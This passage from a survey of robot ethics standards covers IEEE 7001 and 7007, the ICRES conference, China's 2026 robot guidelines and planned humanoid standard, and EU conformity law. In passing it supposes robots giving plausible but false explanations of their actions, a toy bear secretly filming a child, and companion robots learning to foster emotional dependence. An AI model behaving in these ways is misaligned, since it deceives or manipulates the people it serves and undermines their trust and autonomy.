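| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy safety certificate and descriptions of how the makers validated the system |
| Accident investigators | 2 | The data logger |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The ethical risk assessment |

The result is a profile instead of a single grade. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot could pass with only a suitable manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to claim compliance without giving details, and want manufacturers to report the whole profile. They would use an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels are enough. In their second example, a fictional company plans a vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. The company aims for level 3 for accident investigators, but only levels 1 and 2 for users, because the machine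 has few behaviours to explain. It also has to justify leaving out the higher levels.

An auditor examines the machine more directly under 7001 than under 7000. For each level, the auditor determines whether the feature is demonstrably present, which may mean switching on the bear and listening to it. But a feature can be present and still fail to inform the user, as when a four-year-old hears the bear say that it is a robot and still believes that it loves her. A strict auditor could object in such a case, because the standard's definition of transparency requires information in a form meaningful to the stakeholder, but the example does not include any test with children.

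Checking that a robot's explanation is accurate is harder than checking that it gives one. A robot could answer "why did you just do that?" with a plausible story unrelated to the real cause. In a belief-desire-intention agent, engineers could verify that the answer draws on the same beliefs and goals that selected the action. A neural network has no explicit list of beliefs and goals to check the answer against. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. Explanations can also reveal private information, for example about the child who owns the bear.

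A robot can be transparent and still behave badly. A toy bear that filmed a child all day for an advertiser could reach several levels of IEEE 7001 by announcing that it was a robot, describing the filming in its manual and keeping an excellent log. This transparency would help parents, investigators and courts find out what the bear was doing, but they would need another standard or law to stop it.

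### IEEE 7007: ethical terms as logical axioms

An ontology, in computer science, is a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. IEEE 7007 contains five. One defines general terms such as "agent", "plan" and "situation", and the others cover norms and ethical principles, data privacy, transparency and accountability, and handling ethical violations. The ontologies describe ethically driven robotics and automation systems, which the working group abbreviates as ERAS. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) explains that the binding definitions are axioms in first-order logic, with English explanations and diagrams to help readers.

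In this vocabulary, a norm, such as a rule or a law, describes how agents should or should not act. An agent perceives a situation and selects a plan, and an ethical theory can restrict the plans available to the agent. A norm violation occurs when an agent committed to an ethical theory fails to conform to that theory's norms. An "ethical behavior monitor", which can be a software component, another robot or a human, detects the violation.

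These categories are broad. Even an industrial robot that stops whenever it detects movement nearby counts as selecting plans under a simple ethics of duty, though in Moor's terms it would only be an implicit ethical agent.

Houghtaling and colleagues give the example of a robot that advises rescue teams during floods. It follows two norms: rescuers must send emergency services to areas at high risk of flooding, and they must not evacuate people into an unsafe area. In simplified notation, the rule for the prohibition is

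$$\mathit{Unsafe}(a) \land \mathit{Destination}(e,a) \land \mathit{Constrains}(n,e) \rightarrow \mathit{Activated}(n) \land \mathit{Disabled}(e)$$

Here *a* is an area, *e* an evacuation and *n* the prohibition. If the area is unsafe, the evacuation leads to it, and the prohibition applies to that evacuation, then the prohibition becomes active and the evacuation is disabled. A reasoner is a program that derives such consequences automatically. Suppose the rescuers record that a sports hall is unsafe and that bus 7 is due to take people there, and the model links the prohibition to that trip. The reasoner derives that the trip is disabled, even if nobody had noticed the problem.

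Other axioms concern responsibility. A robot acting alone can't bear responsibility for violating a norm, and can share it only for certain violations in which humans are also responsible. A rough paraphrase is

$$\mathit{Robot}(r) \land \mathit{Responsible}(r,v) \rightarrow \exists h\,\big(\mathit{Human}(h) \land \mathit{Responsible}(h,v)\big)$$

which means that if a robot *r* is responsible for a violation *v*, then some human *h* is responsible too. If a hospital's records blame only the robot for a late dose of medicine, a reasoner can infer that at least one person shares the blame. It can't tell whether that person is the designer, the installer or a nurse without further facts. Houghtaling and colleagues defend the restriction on the grounds that robots have neither legal personality nor moral agency. This is close to the British research councils' second principle of robotics, that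 humans are the responsible agents, so the vocabulary is not entirely neutral on moral questions.

The standard is neutral on most of them, however. It contains no norms for robots to follow and no instructions for implementing norms. A manufacturer could use its terms to write a rule that forbids the delivery robot to enter an occupied room, or one that requires it to enter. The vocabulary also has a category for ethical dilemmas, in which two norms conflict or no option is clearly acceptable. A reasoner could flag these cases, but designers would have to decide which norm takes priority.

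There is also a gap between inference and action. "Disabled" is an entry in a database, and it makes no difference unless the robot's control software reads the entry and obeys it. Engineers could state this as a separate specification,

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathit{Disabled}(e) \rightarrow \neg\mathit{Execute}(e)\big)$$

and verify it by model checking. In the flood example even this would not be enough, because the robot only gives advice and a human driver could still set off for the sports hall.

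An auditor can use IEEE 7007 to check that a manufacturer's model is logically consistent and uses terms with their standard meanings, and to work out what its rules imply in a given case. That is useful groundwork for a proof, because lawyers, engineers and ethicists would at least mean the same thing by "violation". But designers are more likely to know OWL, a web language for ontologies that is less expressive than the standard's first-order logic. Houghtaling and colleagues concede that translating the standard into OWL is only approximate and that some axioms have no equivalent. A reasoner that works with the translation could therefore miss consequences of the original standard.

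### Revisions, certification and use

All three standards are still active in 2026. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) also issued the text of 7000 as international standard 24748-7000. IEEE lists no revision of it in progress. Standards that go ten years without a revision lose their active status, so the working groups have until about 2031 to revise them.

Winfield and colleagues hoped that 7001 would lead to more detailed versions for fields such as driving and healthcare, which they saw as one sign of success. As of December 2025, IEEE listed no follow-up project in the working group. ISO/IEC (2025) has also published a taxonomy of transparency information for AI systems, now a European standard too, which manufacturers could choose instead. The group behind 7007 is still active, and IEEE has authorised it to write an ontology of AI risks, P7007.1, that builds on 7007.

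Certification is less developed. IEEE has an ethics certification programme called CertifAIEd, formerly ECPAIS, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) cites its training course for assessors. Houghtaling and colleagues suggest combining the 7007 vocabulary with the programme's methods. They add that a certifier would have to check security, privacy and safety features that the vocabulary does not specifically cover.

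Most of the documented uses of 7000 involve software. Besides the telemedicine company and Yoma, the encyclopedia entry *Value-based engineering* mentions Vienna's online platform for citizens and an ethical assessment of cultured meat. NATO's standards catalogue entry, *IEEE Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design*, suggests that the alliance considers 7000 relevant but doesn't show that anyone there has applied it. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) says the series gives designers rich guidance, but argues that without enforcement it may do less about large-scale risks than binding law such as the EU's AI Act.

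The series may need to expand to cover humanoid robots. In September 2025 an IEEE study group published *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a plan for standards on humanoids' classification, stability and interaction with people. The group warns that a lifelike body encourages people to trust a robot too much and to become emotionally dependent on it. It collected 50 survey responses, in which the most common view of appearance was that a human shape makes people overestimate what a robot can do. On safety, respondents wrote mostly about physical harm, and the group calls their neglect of psychological safety a "blind spot".

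The group recommends building on 7001 for humanoids that work as receptionists or home assistants. A robot that could accurately answer "what would you do if I fell?" might correct some of the inflated expectations. In 12 interviews, people who were not engineers said they wanted robots with empathy and an understanding of human emotions, but these are also the qualities most likely to make a lonely person attached to a machine. A team that followed IEEE 7000 would have to record empathy as something stakeholders value, and then treat dependence as a risk of providing it.

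In June 2026 IEEE authorised a project on this problem, P7027, *Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction*. It concerns robots that interact with people repeatedly in homes, schools and care, and covers over-attachment, confusion between a robot and a human caregiver, and robots that replace human relationships. Another group has been working since 2022 on P7017, which deals with the design and governance of human-robot interaction. Both will be recommended practices, without mandatory requirements.

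## The International Conference on Robot Ethics and Standards

The International Conference on Robot Ethics and Standards (ICRES) is a small, nearly annual meeting where engineers, philosophers and lawyers present papers on how robots should treat people. Reviewers select the papers, but the conference has no power to adopt standards. Committees at bodies such as BSI and the IEEE vote on the standards that manufacturers can follow. Some committee members attend meetings like ICRES, where they can pick up ideas and terms for that work.

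### From Lisbon to Cranfield

A robotics institute and the University of Lisbon's Centre of Philosophy launched the conference series in 2015, according to euRobotics' *Back where it began ICRES coming home* (2024). The first meeting, on 23 and 24 October of that year, was called the International Conference on Robot Ethics, but standards were already one of its aims. Ferreira, Kadar and colleagues (2017) edited the proceedings, *A World with Robots*, which were meant to promote "more precise safety standards and ethical frameworks". The second meeting, in 2017, had "Safety Standards" in its title, and the third, in 2018, had the present name.

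The CLAWAR Association, named after climbing and walking robots, now organises the conference with a different host each time. Recent hosts were Utrecht University in 2023, Keio University in Japan in 2024 and Porto's School of Engineering in 2025. Cranfield University in England hosted the eleventh edition on 17–18 September 2026, directly after CLAWAR's own robotics conference. Two of its four general chairs, the control engineer Osman Tokhi and Maria Isabel Ferreira of the University of Lisbon, also edited the 2015 proceedings.

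The conference has stayed small. *Hybrid Worlds* (Bringsjord, Tokhi and colleagues, 2018) reports 22 articles from 11 countries at the third edition, including four plenary lectures. *Sustainable Ethics and Values in the Design and Regulation of Robotics* (2024) reports 20 presentations and seven invited or plenary lectures at the eighth.

### What people present there

Most papers are about social, legal and safety questions. The 2015 proceedings have 19 chapters, on subjects such as liability, ageing societies, research with children and factory work. Three are about military robots. Judging by their titles, only two are formal. One expresses normative decisions in predicate logic, and the other, by the logician Selmer Bringsjord, sets out an ethical hierarchy for robots and persons. No title mentions a standard. Titles are a crude measure, since a chapter on factory safety may well discuss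 standards at length. But the call for papers for Cranfield had a similar balance, with two of its 16 topics on standards and one on "formal and mathematical frameworks".

The conference continues to include formal work partly because Bringsjord's group helps to run it. The group's university, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, hosted the 2018 edition, and Bringsjord's colleague Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu has co-chaired scientific or programme committees since then. Researchers in this field also have other venues, such as the workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots (FEAR), which *Welcome to FEAR 2026* announced for 3 November 2026.

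*Robotics and Well-Being* (2019), the book from the 2017 meeting, includes a paper by the group that formally models self-sacrifice. The model extends the doctrine of double effect, which permits some actions with bad side effects as long as nobody intends the bad effects. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, explain that the original doctrine can't account for self-sacrifice. It forbids a bodyguard to use a bystander as a shield against a bullet, and if applied literally it also seems to forbid the bodyguard to use their own body. The group revised the doctrine to cover such cases. In 2020 it presented a method for choosing the action most likely to fulfil an obligation when an agent's beliefs conflict, and tested it on the 2009 landing of an airliner on the Hudson River. A standards committee could take a precise statement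 of a principle from this kind of work, but it would still have to decide whether to adopt the principle.

Other papers describe research that has only just begun. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, introduced a three-year project on how a robot can reconcile the answers that different ethical theories give. At Porto, Malheiro, Guedes and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Ethics in EPS@ISEP Robotics Projects*, used a language model to refine a list of ethics keywords and then searched for them in papers by student robotics teams. They conclude that the students were aware of ethical considerations and built them into their designs. The first conclusion is easier to accept than the second, because a keyword shows only that the students wrote about an issue. Malheiro and colleagues also suggest using the method to monitor compliance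 with policies on responsible innovation, but companies could easily learn to include the keywords whether or not they comply.

The conference has also expanded beyond robots. The Porto proceedings, *Crisis or Redemption with AI and Robotics?* (2025), include chapters on the control of artificial general intelligence and on the law of "AITubers" (AI characters in online videos).

### How a meeting can help to make a norm

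Committees need terms before they can write requirements, and a conference paper is an easy way to propose one. *Introducing the concept of repurposing robots* (2023), presented at Utrecht, is about giving robots a new use to lengthen their working lives. BS 8611 already lists environmental hazards, so a future committee could recommend repurposing as a mitigation. The paper presents the difficulties of repurposing as topics for future research.

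Meetings also help committees find new members. Two of the keynote speakers in 2017 represented standards work, Raja Chatila for the IEEE's ethics initiative and Gurvinder Virk for several ISO groups on robots, according to Robohub's *Overview of the International Conference on Robot Ethics and Safety Standards* (2017). Someone in the audience could have joined an IEEE working group soon afterwards, but there are no published figures on how many people did. Virk also advises ICRES, and in March 2026 he and Tokhi were on the programme of a Royal Academy of Engineering session on extending robot safety standards to more kinds of service robots.

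Researchers can use a conference to report how a standard worked when they tried it. Winfield and Winkle did this for BS 8611 with their fictional teddy bear. Winfield's keynote for Cranfield was about simulated robot accidents, which volunteers acted out with real robots and then investigated. Such simulations are a good way to test the part of IEEE 7001 that deals with accident investigators. If the investigators can't work out from the robot's log why it hit someone, the log needs more detail, and a group drafting a standard can learn this before anyone is hurt in a real accident.

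Conferences and workshops also let critics be heard. A workshop in Sheffield in April 2016, listed in PT-AI's *Events & Projects on ethical, legal and socio-economic issues of robotics*, discussed the British research councils' five principles of robotics. A journal later published the principles with commentaries from critics. At ICRES in 2017, Rodolphe Gelin explained how difficult safety had become for manufacturers. The public seemed to expect more of robots than of other machines. Other participants suggested licensing robot operators, because an owner can change how a robot behaves by retraining it. A standards committee can ignore these criticisms and suggestions, but it has to respond to a formal objection from one of its members.

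### From a Dagstuhl seminar to an IEEE document

Documented cases of a meeting leading to a norm are hard to find. The best candidate is Seminar 16222, "Engineering Moral Agents", held in 2016 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre where invited computer scientists spend a week discussing one subject. The seminar led to the position paper by Charisi and colleagues, finished in November 2017. Its nine authors, who include philosophers and engineers, discuss verification "particularly with a view towards the requirements of future legislation". They point out that a machine has no motive of its own to behave ethically, so its designers, users and regulators each need to be able to check that it does.

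*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), by Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster, describes a way to prove that a program follows a ranking of ethical principles, with an unmanned aircraft as an example. The University of Manchester submitted the paper to a national research assessment, stating that the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* cites it in the part on embedding values in autonomous systems.

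The verification paper appeared in March 2016, before the seminar, and the university lists organising the seminar among the invitations that followed from the paper. The seminar therefore did not produce the work that the IEEE cited. At most, it helped the researchers develop their ideas and become better known.

The same few people also appear at every stage. Dennis, Fisher and Slavkovik wrote the verification paper and then the position paper. Winfield, who also co-wrote the position paper, helped to draft BS 8611 and IEEE 7001, and Dennis co-wrote the paper that introduced the draft of 7001. This overlap could be read as a small circle citing itself, but an idea usually reaches a committee because somebody brings it there. The draft of 7001, for example, has a clause on letting certifiers repeat a manufacturer's checks, which a verification specialist could be expected to ask for.

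Showing influence would require successive drafts of a clause and the comments submitted between them. If the clause about repeating the checks was missing from an early draft and appeared after a comment from Dennis, that would be strong evidence. A citation is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone involved in *Ethically Aligned Design* knew the research, not that the research changed any recommendation. The university also had a reason to mention the citation, because it wanted the assessors to rate the paper highly.

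### Sanremo, We Robot and the ICRA workshops

The First International Symposium on Roboethics, held in Sanremo, Italy, in 2004, was an important predecessor of ICRES. The roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio, who had coined the word "roboethics", helped organise the symposium and later sat on the scientific committee for ICRES 2026. The symposium's most visible legacy is probably the word "roboethics", which gave researchers from different fields a name for their common subject.

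We Robot, which began in 2012, is closer to law and public policy than ICRES is. It met in the United States and Canada until its April 2026 edition in Berlin, where the organisers planned to compare how countries regulate robots and AI (Tech Policy Lab's *WeRobot 2026*). The programme committee listed in We Robot (2026) is mostly academics, many of them lawyers, but includes a former head of unit at Germany's digital ministry. The programme had a two-hour panel on safety assurance, standards and audits, and papers on subjects such as who should own robots. Somebody who wants to influence a statute would probably do better there than at ICRES, where more of the speakers write technical standards.

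Workshops at the IEEE's International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) reach engineers who might never go to an ethics conference. The organisers of the Responsible Robotics workshop, held at ICRA in Yokohama in May 2024, wanted to start a new global research community. One contribution was about whether autonomous surgical robots should be regarded as surgeons, which affects whether to certify them like tools or license them like people.

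Such workshops address a subject that has received little attention at robotics conferences. In 2019, workshop organisers at the IT University of Copenhagen searched ten years of proceedings from IROS, another large robotics conference. Among roughly 10,000 results, they found eight for "ethics" or "ethical". The figure may well be higher now, since the search came before most of the IEEE 7000 series.

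### Who takes part

Manufacturers have been involved in ICRES from the start, but in small numbers. Three of the 32 members of the 2026 scientific committee list a company: Vega Systems, the consultancy PA Consulting and, alongside a university post, Heron Robots. None works for a large robot manufacturer. In 2024 the sponsors included Kawasaki Heavy Industries and a research company of the electronics group Omron. That year's programme had a workshop for industry and academia, but all nine panellists named in ICRES's *産学連携ワークショップ* (Industry–Academia Collaboration Workshop) came from universities or public research institutes. We Robot has a similar gap. It invites people who design, build and deploy robots, but the sponsors listed in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *We Robot 2027* are academic bodies and a law society.

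The absence of manufacturers matters less than it might seem, because they can join the standards committees themselves. Users have fewer ways to take part. The ICRES committee has no member from a patients' group, a trade union or an association of care homes. The call for papers includes user studies, but researchers choose the questions in those studies. A roboticist might not think to ask about staffing, for example, which worried most of the patients and relatives in the German nursing-robot project.

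Attending is also expensive. A care worker who went to the Cranfield conference without presenting a paper would have paid £400, or £320 as a member of the CLAWAR Association, plus £127 if they needed a visa. The 300-page Porto proceedings cost 299.55 francs at a Swiss bookseller.

People from poorer countries face the same fees on lower salaries, and they are almost absent from the committee. Ten of the 32 members work in the United Kingdom, seven elsewhere in Europe, six in Japan, four in South Korea, four in the United States and one in Brazil. None works in Africa, India or China. By contrast, the organisers of a June 2026 workshop at ICRA promised speakers from both the global north and the global south. The topics in the Cranfield call included whether ethical frameworks should be universal or specific to a region, and the committee's members can bring only a limited range of experience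 to that question.

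## China's robot ethics guidelines and its planned mandatory standard for humanoids

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued final, voluntary ethics guidelines for research on intelligent robots. On 2 December, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed that a mandatory national standard be written on the ethical design of humanoids, meaning robots with a human-like body.

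China's humanoid industry is growing fast. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026) cites an official who put the country's output at more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and expected over 100,000 for the full year. Some humanoids are meant to keep people company. In June the manufacturer UBTech launched the U1, a lifelike series that starts at 119,800 yuan (about $17,600). UBTech markets the robots for "emotional companionship" but insists they are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". By 8 July the company had more than 13,000 pre-orders, over ten times its sales of full-size humanoids in all of 2025, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026).

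### The guidelines for researchers

The AI ethics subcommittee of China's National Science and Technology Ethics Committee wrote the guidelines. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) lists the principles: putting people first and enhancing their well-being; safety and controllability under human oversight; privacy; fairness and inclusiveness; and responsibility with accountability. In Science and Technology Daily's *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (2026), Li Tao of Nankai University interprets "people first" to mean that human safety takes priority whenever it conflicts with technical efficiency, and oversight to mean that people can actually understand, judge and intervene.

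The general requirements apply to all intelligent robots. A robot should carry an easily recognised mark of what it is and must not imitate a human so closely that people mistake it for one. Humans must be able to take control and to pause, adjust or stop it. Two kinds of research carry a higher risk and come under special requirements:

- Research on robots for children, older people or people with disabilities, or on robots that interact emotionally with anyone. Developers should assess how attached users may become and how hard they may find it to stop, and should build in a way to end the relationship. They must not optimise the robot for longer use or stronger attachment.
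- Research on highly autonomous robots, such as those that keep learning, and on robots that undergo major changes. Developers should specify which decisions need a human's confirmation. After a major update, a new function or a move to a new setting, they should repeat the risk assessment.

A home-care robot that chats with an 80-year-old and learns her habits would fall into both categories. BS 8611 already lists addiction to robots as an ethical hazard, but the Chinese ban on optimising for attachment is more specific because it concerns a choice that developers usually write down.

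Developers bear the main responsibility. Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, wants them to manage risk, data and human oversight throughout a project, keep records that others can audit, and disclose their interests. Ethics review committees should approve projects at the start and follow them as they change, and researchers should take ethics training.

People's Daily's *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引* (2026) describes the guidelines as "for reference" by research institutions and researchers, so ignoring them breaks no law. Ethics committees may still give them some force. The *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), trial measures from the science ministry and nine other bodies, require ethics review for research that tests, surveys or observes people. A laboratory that wants to try a companion robot on care-home residents therefore needs a committee's approval, and the committee can use the guidelines to decide what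 to ask. A company that sells a finished robot without doing such research would not need this approval.

### The proposal for a mandatory standard

MIIT's planned standard is for finished products. Its working title translates as *Humanoid robots: ethical design requirements*, and it is one of nine mandatory standards the ministry wants for humanoids. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that the other eight cover subjects such as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, cryptography and data recording. The ethics standard is for humanoids that work close to people in home care, elderly care, childcare and public services.

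The ministry's notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), lists the planned standard as one of nine projects applying for approval. Several news outlets have called it a draft standard, which overstates its progress. Anyone who objects can email a form between 3 and 9 December. If the authorities approve the project, the drafters still have to write the detailed text and consult on it before the government can adopt it. *China's humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), from the automated news digest AiSeek, gives the development time as 18 months, so the standard would be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest.

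The proposal is also part of a larger programme. In August MIIT consulted on a plan to complete at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, and one area of the plan covers ethical constraints and social impact assessment, according to Xinhua's *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (2026). Earlier efforts were voluntary. In 2024 Shanghai published governance guidelines for humanoids that any organisation could sign. In July 2026 two industry groups issued an initiative on companion robots, days after UBTech launched the U1.

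Chinese law forbids anyone to make, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory standard. It therefore limits mandatory national standards to health, safety, security, the environment and the basic needs of economic and social management. To cover emotional dependence, MIIT would presumably have to treat it as a matter of health or social management.

### Which clauses an inspector could check

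Some of the proposed clauses would make it much easier than others to check whether a robot complies. The table lists the clauses from Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), roughly from easiest to hardest to check. The checks and open questions are suggestions, since the standard's detailed text does not exist yet.

| Proposed clause | Possible check | What the drafters need to define |
|---|---|---|
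| One-touch switch for the emotional mode | Press it in many situations; model-check the control software | What the mode includes |
| Continuous notice that this is a robot | Watch and listen while the robot is on | Whether a light is enough |
| User's confirmation before intimate contact | Look for any run in which contact starts without it | "Intimate", and how long a confirmation lasts |
| Timed deletion of data, and permanent erasure when the robot is scrapped | Try to recover the data | The time limits, and whether they cover copies on a company's servers |
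| Encrypted biometric data and a tamper-proof identifier | Security tests | How skilled an attacker to assume |
| Automatic protection in private settings | Staged scenes, with a maximum error rate | Which settings are private |
| Limits on "excessive" emotional companionship | Usage records | "Excessive" |
| No inducing of emotional dependence | Studies of users | Dependence, and the robot's share in causing it |

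Engineers can state the first three clauses as timed properties. Researchers have designed whole languages for timed rules, but two small additions to the notation for the care-home delivery robot are enough here. With an assumed limit of one second, the rule for the switch is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathit{press} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 1\,\mathrm{s}}\,(\neg\mathit{emotional}\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{reactivate})\big)$$

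**G** again means "always", **F** with its subscript means "at some moment within the next second", and **W** means "unless and until". The whole formula means that whenever the user presses the switch, the emotional mode turns off within a second and stays off unless the user turns it back on.

The last part matters most for a proof. An inspector who presses the button in a laboratory will see the mode turn off and may be satisfied. But the robot might install an update that night and restart with its factory settings, which include the emotional mode. A user who had turned the mode off because it was confusing her mother might not notice for days. A model checker that covers restarts would find the sequence of press, update and restart, and report a violation.

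The rule for intimate contact looks backwards in time:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathit{begin} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{withdraw}\ \mathbf{S}_{\le 10\,\mathrm{min}}\ \mathit{confirm})\big)$$

**S** means "since". The rule requires that whenever the robot begins intimate contact, the user has confirmed it within the last ten minutes and has not withdrawn the confirmation since. The ten-minute limit is again an assumption. Writing the rule out also shows that it applies only when contact begins. Another rule is needed to make the robot let go within a second or two if the user changes her mind during a hug. The published summary of the proposal mentions active confirmation but not withdrawal, so the drafters should probably add a rule for withdrawal.

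The notice is simple to verify if a light on the robot's chest counts, because the software only has to keep the light on whenever the robot is on. But a blind user wouldn't see the light, and a spoken reminder every few minutes would be hard to bear at night. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes the clause both as constant identification and as periodic reminders, which are different requirements.

These proofs depend on what the variables stand for, as the proof about the occupied room did. In the first formula, *emotional* is presumably a software setting. The U1 uses what UBTech calls an emotional large language model, and the company says it recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. If one model produces everything a robot says, turning off the setting might stop the robot from analysing the user's face but leave it talking as warmly as before. The user could then reasonably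 complain even though the proof was correct. The drafters could avoid this by listing what must stop, such as emotion recognition, expressions of affection and conversations that the robot starts without a practical reason. Emotion recognition is easy to check in the software, but checking the other two requires people to judge samples of the robot's speech.

### A measure of emotional dependence, and why it fails

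The rule "Do not induce emotional dependence" cannot be written as a formula as it stands, because dependence is a state of the user. A regulator would need a measurable proxy. For example, it could count users as dependent if, three months after buying the robot, they spend more than two hours a day talking with it for company. It could then fail any robot model for which more than 5% of users meet that threshold.

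This measure has the advantage that the robot's own log supplies the data. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 robots and 80 users exceed two hours. The model fails because 8% is above the 5% limit. Psychologists then interview all 1,000 users and find 60 who are dependent in a sense most people would recognise, because they have dropped friends or panic when the robot goes in for repair. Only 20 of these 60 are among the 80. The measure has therefore missed two-thirds of the dependent users, and three-quarters of the people it picked out are not dependent. One of them might be a widower who chats with the robot all afternoon and still plays cards with his neighbours every evening.

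The manufacturer can also pass without helping anybody. It could end each conversation after an hour and 55 minutes, or have the robot talk about its owner's day while folding laundry and log the time as housework. The measure also doesn't test whether the robot "induced" the dependence. Lonely people are more likely to buy a companion robot, so a robot could have many dependent users without having made any of them dependent. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to versions with and without a suspect feature, such as sounding hurt when the owner says goodbye, and compare the two groups after several months.

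The research guidelines take a more promising approach. Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026) reports that they forbid developers to optimise robots for longer use or stronger attachment. An auditor can check this by reading the training objectives and managers' targets, and a company that rewards its software for minutes of conversation would fail. The rule would miss a company that trains on user satisfaction, if users give the highest ratings to the robots they are most attached to. It would still rule out the most obvious way of producing dependence, without requiring anyone to measure users' feelings.

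### How a voluntary standard gains legal force in the EU

The European Union gives standards legal weight without making them compulsory. A law sets broad requirements, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write standards with the technical detail. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then assume that a product complying with this "harmonised" standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"), although they can still show that it doesn't. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then show in some other way that the product meets the law.

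Robot makers know this system from machine safety. EN ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, became a harmonised standard under the Machinery Directive. The Machinery Regulation replaces that directive on 20 January 2027, and standards will give a presumption of conformity with the new law only after the Commission publishes their references under it. The regulation also includes a few ethical requirements. Manufacturers will have to consider the psychological stress of interacting with a machine and, where relevant, make the machine tell people what it is going to do and why. If a machine's safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning, an independent body has to assess it even if the manufacturer has followed every standard.

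The AI Act applies in stages. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI that manipulates people, or exploits weaknesses due to age or disability, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Since 2 August 2026 providers have had to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. In May 2026 Parliament and Council negotiators agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. The agreed dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The negotiators also agreed that the Commission would add AI requirements for machinery under the Machinery Regulation instead of applying the AI Act's requirements directly.

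The AI Act's presumption of conformity covers the requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. It does not cover the ban on manipulation or the duty to disclose that a system is AI, which are the closest European counterparts to China's clauses on dependence and identity. A manufacturer that fully complied with a European standard on companion robots could therefore still have to defend itself against a charge of manipulation.

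In the EU, a manufacturer with an unusual design could offer a formal proof as part of its case that the product meets the law. In China, the manufacturer would have to meet the clauses of the standard itself, so a proof would be useful only if the standard accepted it as evidence or if the manufacturer used it to find faults before inspection.

### Whether to bind manufacturers now

The best argument for a mandatory standard is that it would bind competing companies equally. A robot that its owner can't bear to leave helps sell subscriptions and upgrades, so a company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. Voluntary norms leave that commercial pressure in place. Some of the clauses are also much cheaper to follow before production, because a manufacturer can easily add a physical switch and a tamper-proof identifier to a design, but not to 100,000 robots already in people's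 homes. MIIT also says that existing standards don't cover features particular to humanoids, such as simulated emotion.

Critics can reply that nobody yet knows how to measure dependence, the harm that matters most. Without an agreed test, inspectors can either ignore the dependence clause or apply it as they see fit, and a small company has little defence against an inspector who dislikes its robot. Companionship also does some people good, and the ministry acknowledges the benefits, especially for older people, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. A manufacturer afraid of the clause might make its robots cold to everyone, including the widower with the card games. A care home could also use the single switch to turn off the emotional mode of a resident's robot, to keep her quiet or save time. The drafters will have to decide whether "the user" is the resident or whoever pays for the robot.

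Chinese social media users and some researchers have linked the concern about robot partners to the country's falling marriage and birth rates, though MIIT has not given this as a reason. The motive matters because the same clause could serve both to stop companies from exploiting lonely customers, which is consumer protection, and to discourage adults from preferring a robot to a spouse, which is a much more contested aim.

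The procedure does little to settle such questions. The public has seven days to comment, compared with at least two months for a British draft standard, although the Chinese comments concern only whether to start the work. The drafters include the robot manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot. These companies know well what a robot's software can do, but they also have an interest in a definition of "emotional mode" that their current products already meet. Care home residents and their families also have a stake in that definition, but coverage of the proposal doesn't mention them among the drafters.

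In Xinmin Weekly (2025), the philosopher Yang Qingfeng argues for a middle course in which a humanoid's basic ethical settings contain rigid values, but the robot has some freedom to learn without supervision. A robot that learns this way can discover that a sad voice keeps its owner in the room. The fixed settings would therefore have to limit what the robot may learn to do, and engineers would have to check them again after it has learned.

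It seems more sensible to split the clauses by how well anyone can check them. The switch, the notice, the confirmation and most of the data rules can become binding once the drafters define their terms. The ban on optimising for attachment could also become binding, with audits of company records. The wider ban on inducing dependence would be better as guidance until researchers have a working measure of dependence. The standard could speed up that research by requiring manufacturers to fund independent studies of their users. The studies would need users' consent to keep some records longer, because the standard would otherwise require the robots to delete them.

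## An unmanned aircraft that ranks ethical concerns, and the certification of aircraft software

The drafters of China's standard for humanoid robots have not yet decided what evidence to accept, but aviation regulators already accept mathematical proof as evidence about aircraft software. Researchers at the University of Liverpool and their partners have tried to extend such proofs to the software that would replace an aircraft's pilot. They began with the law of the air, then added a ranking of ethical concerns for emergencies in which no lawful plan works.

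### Proof as evidence in aircraft certification

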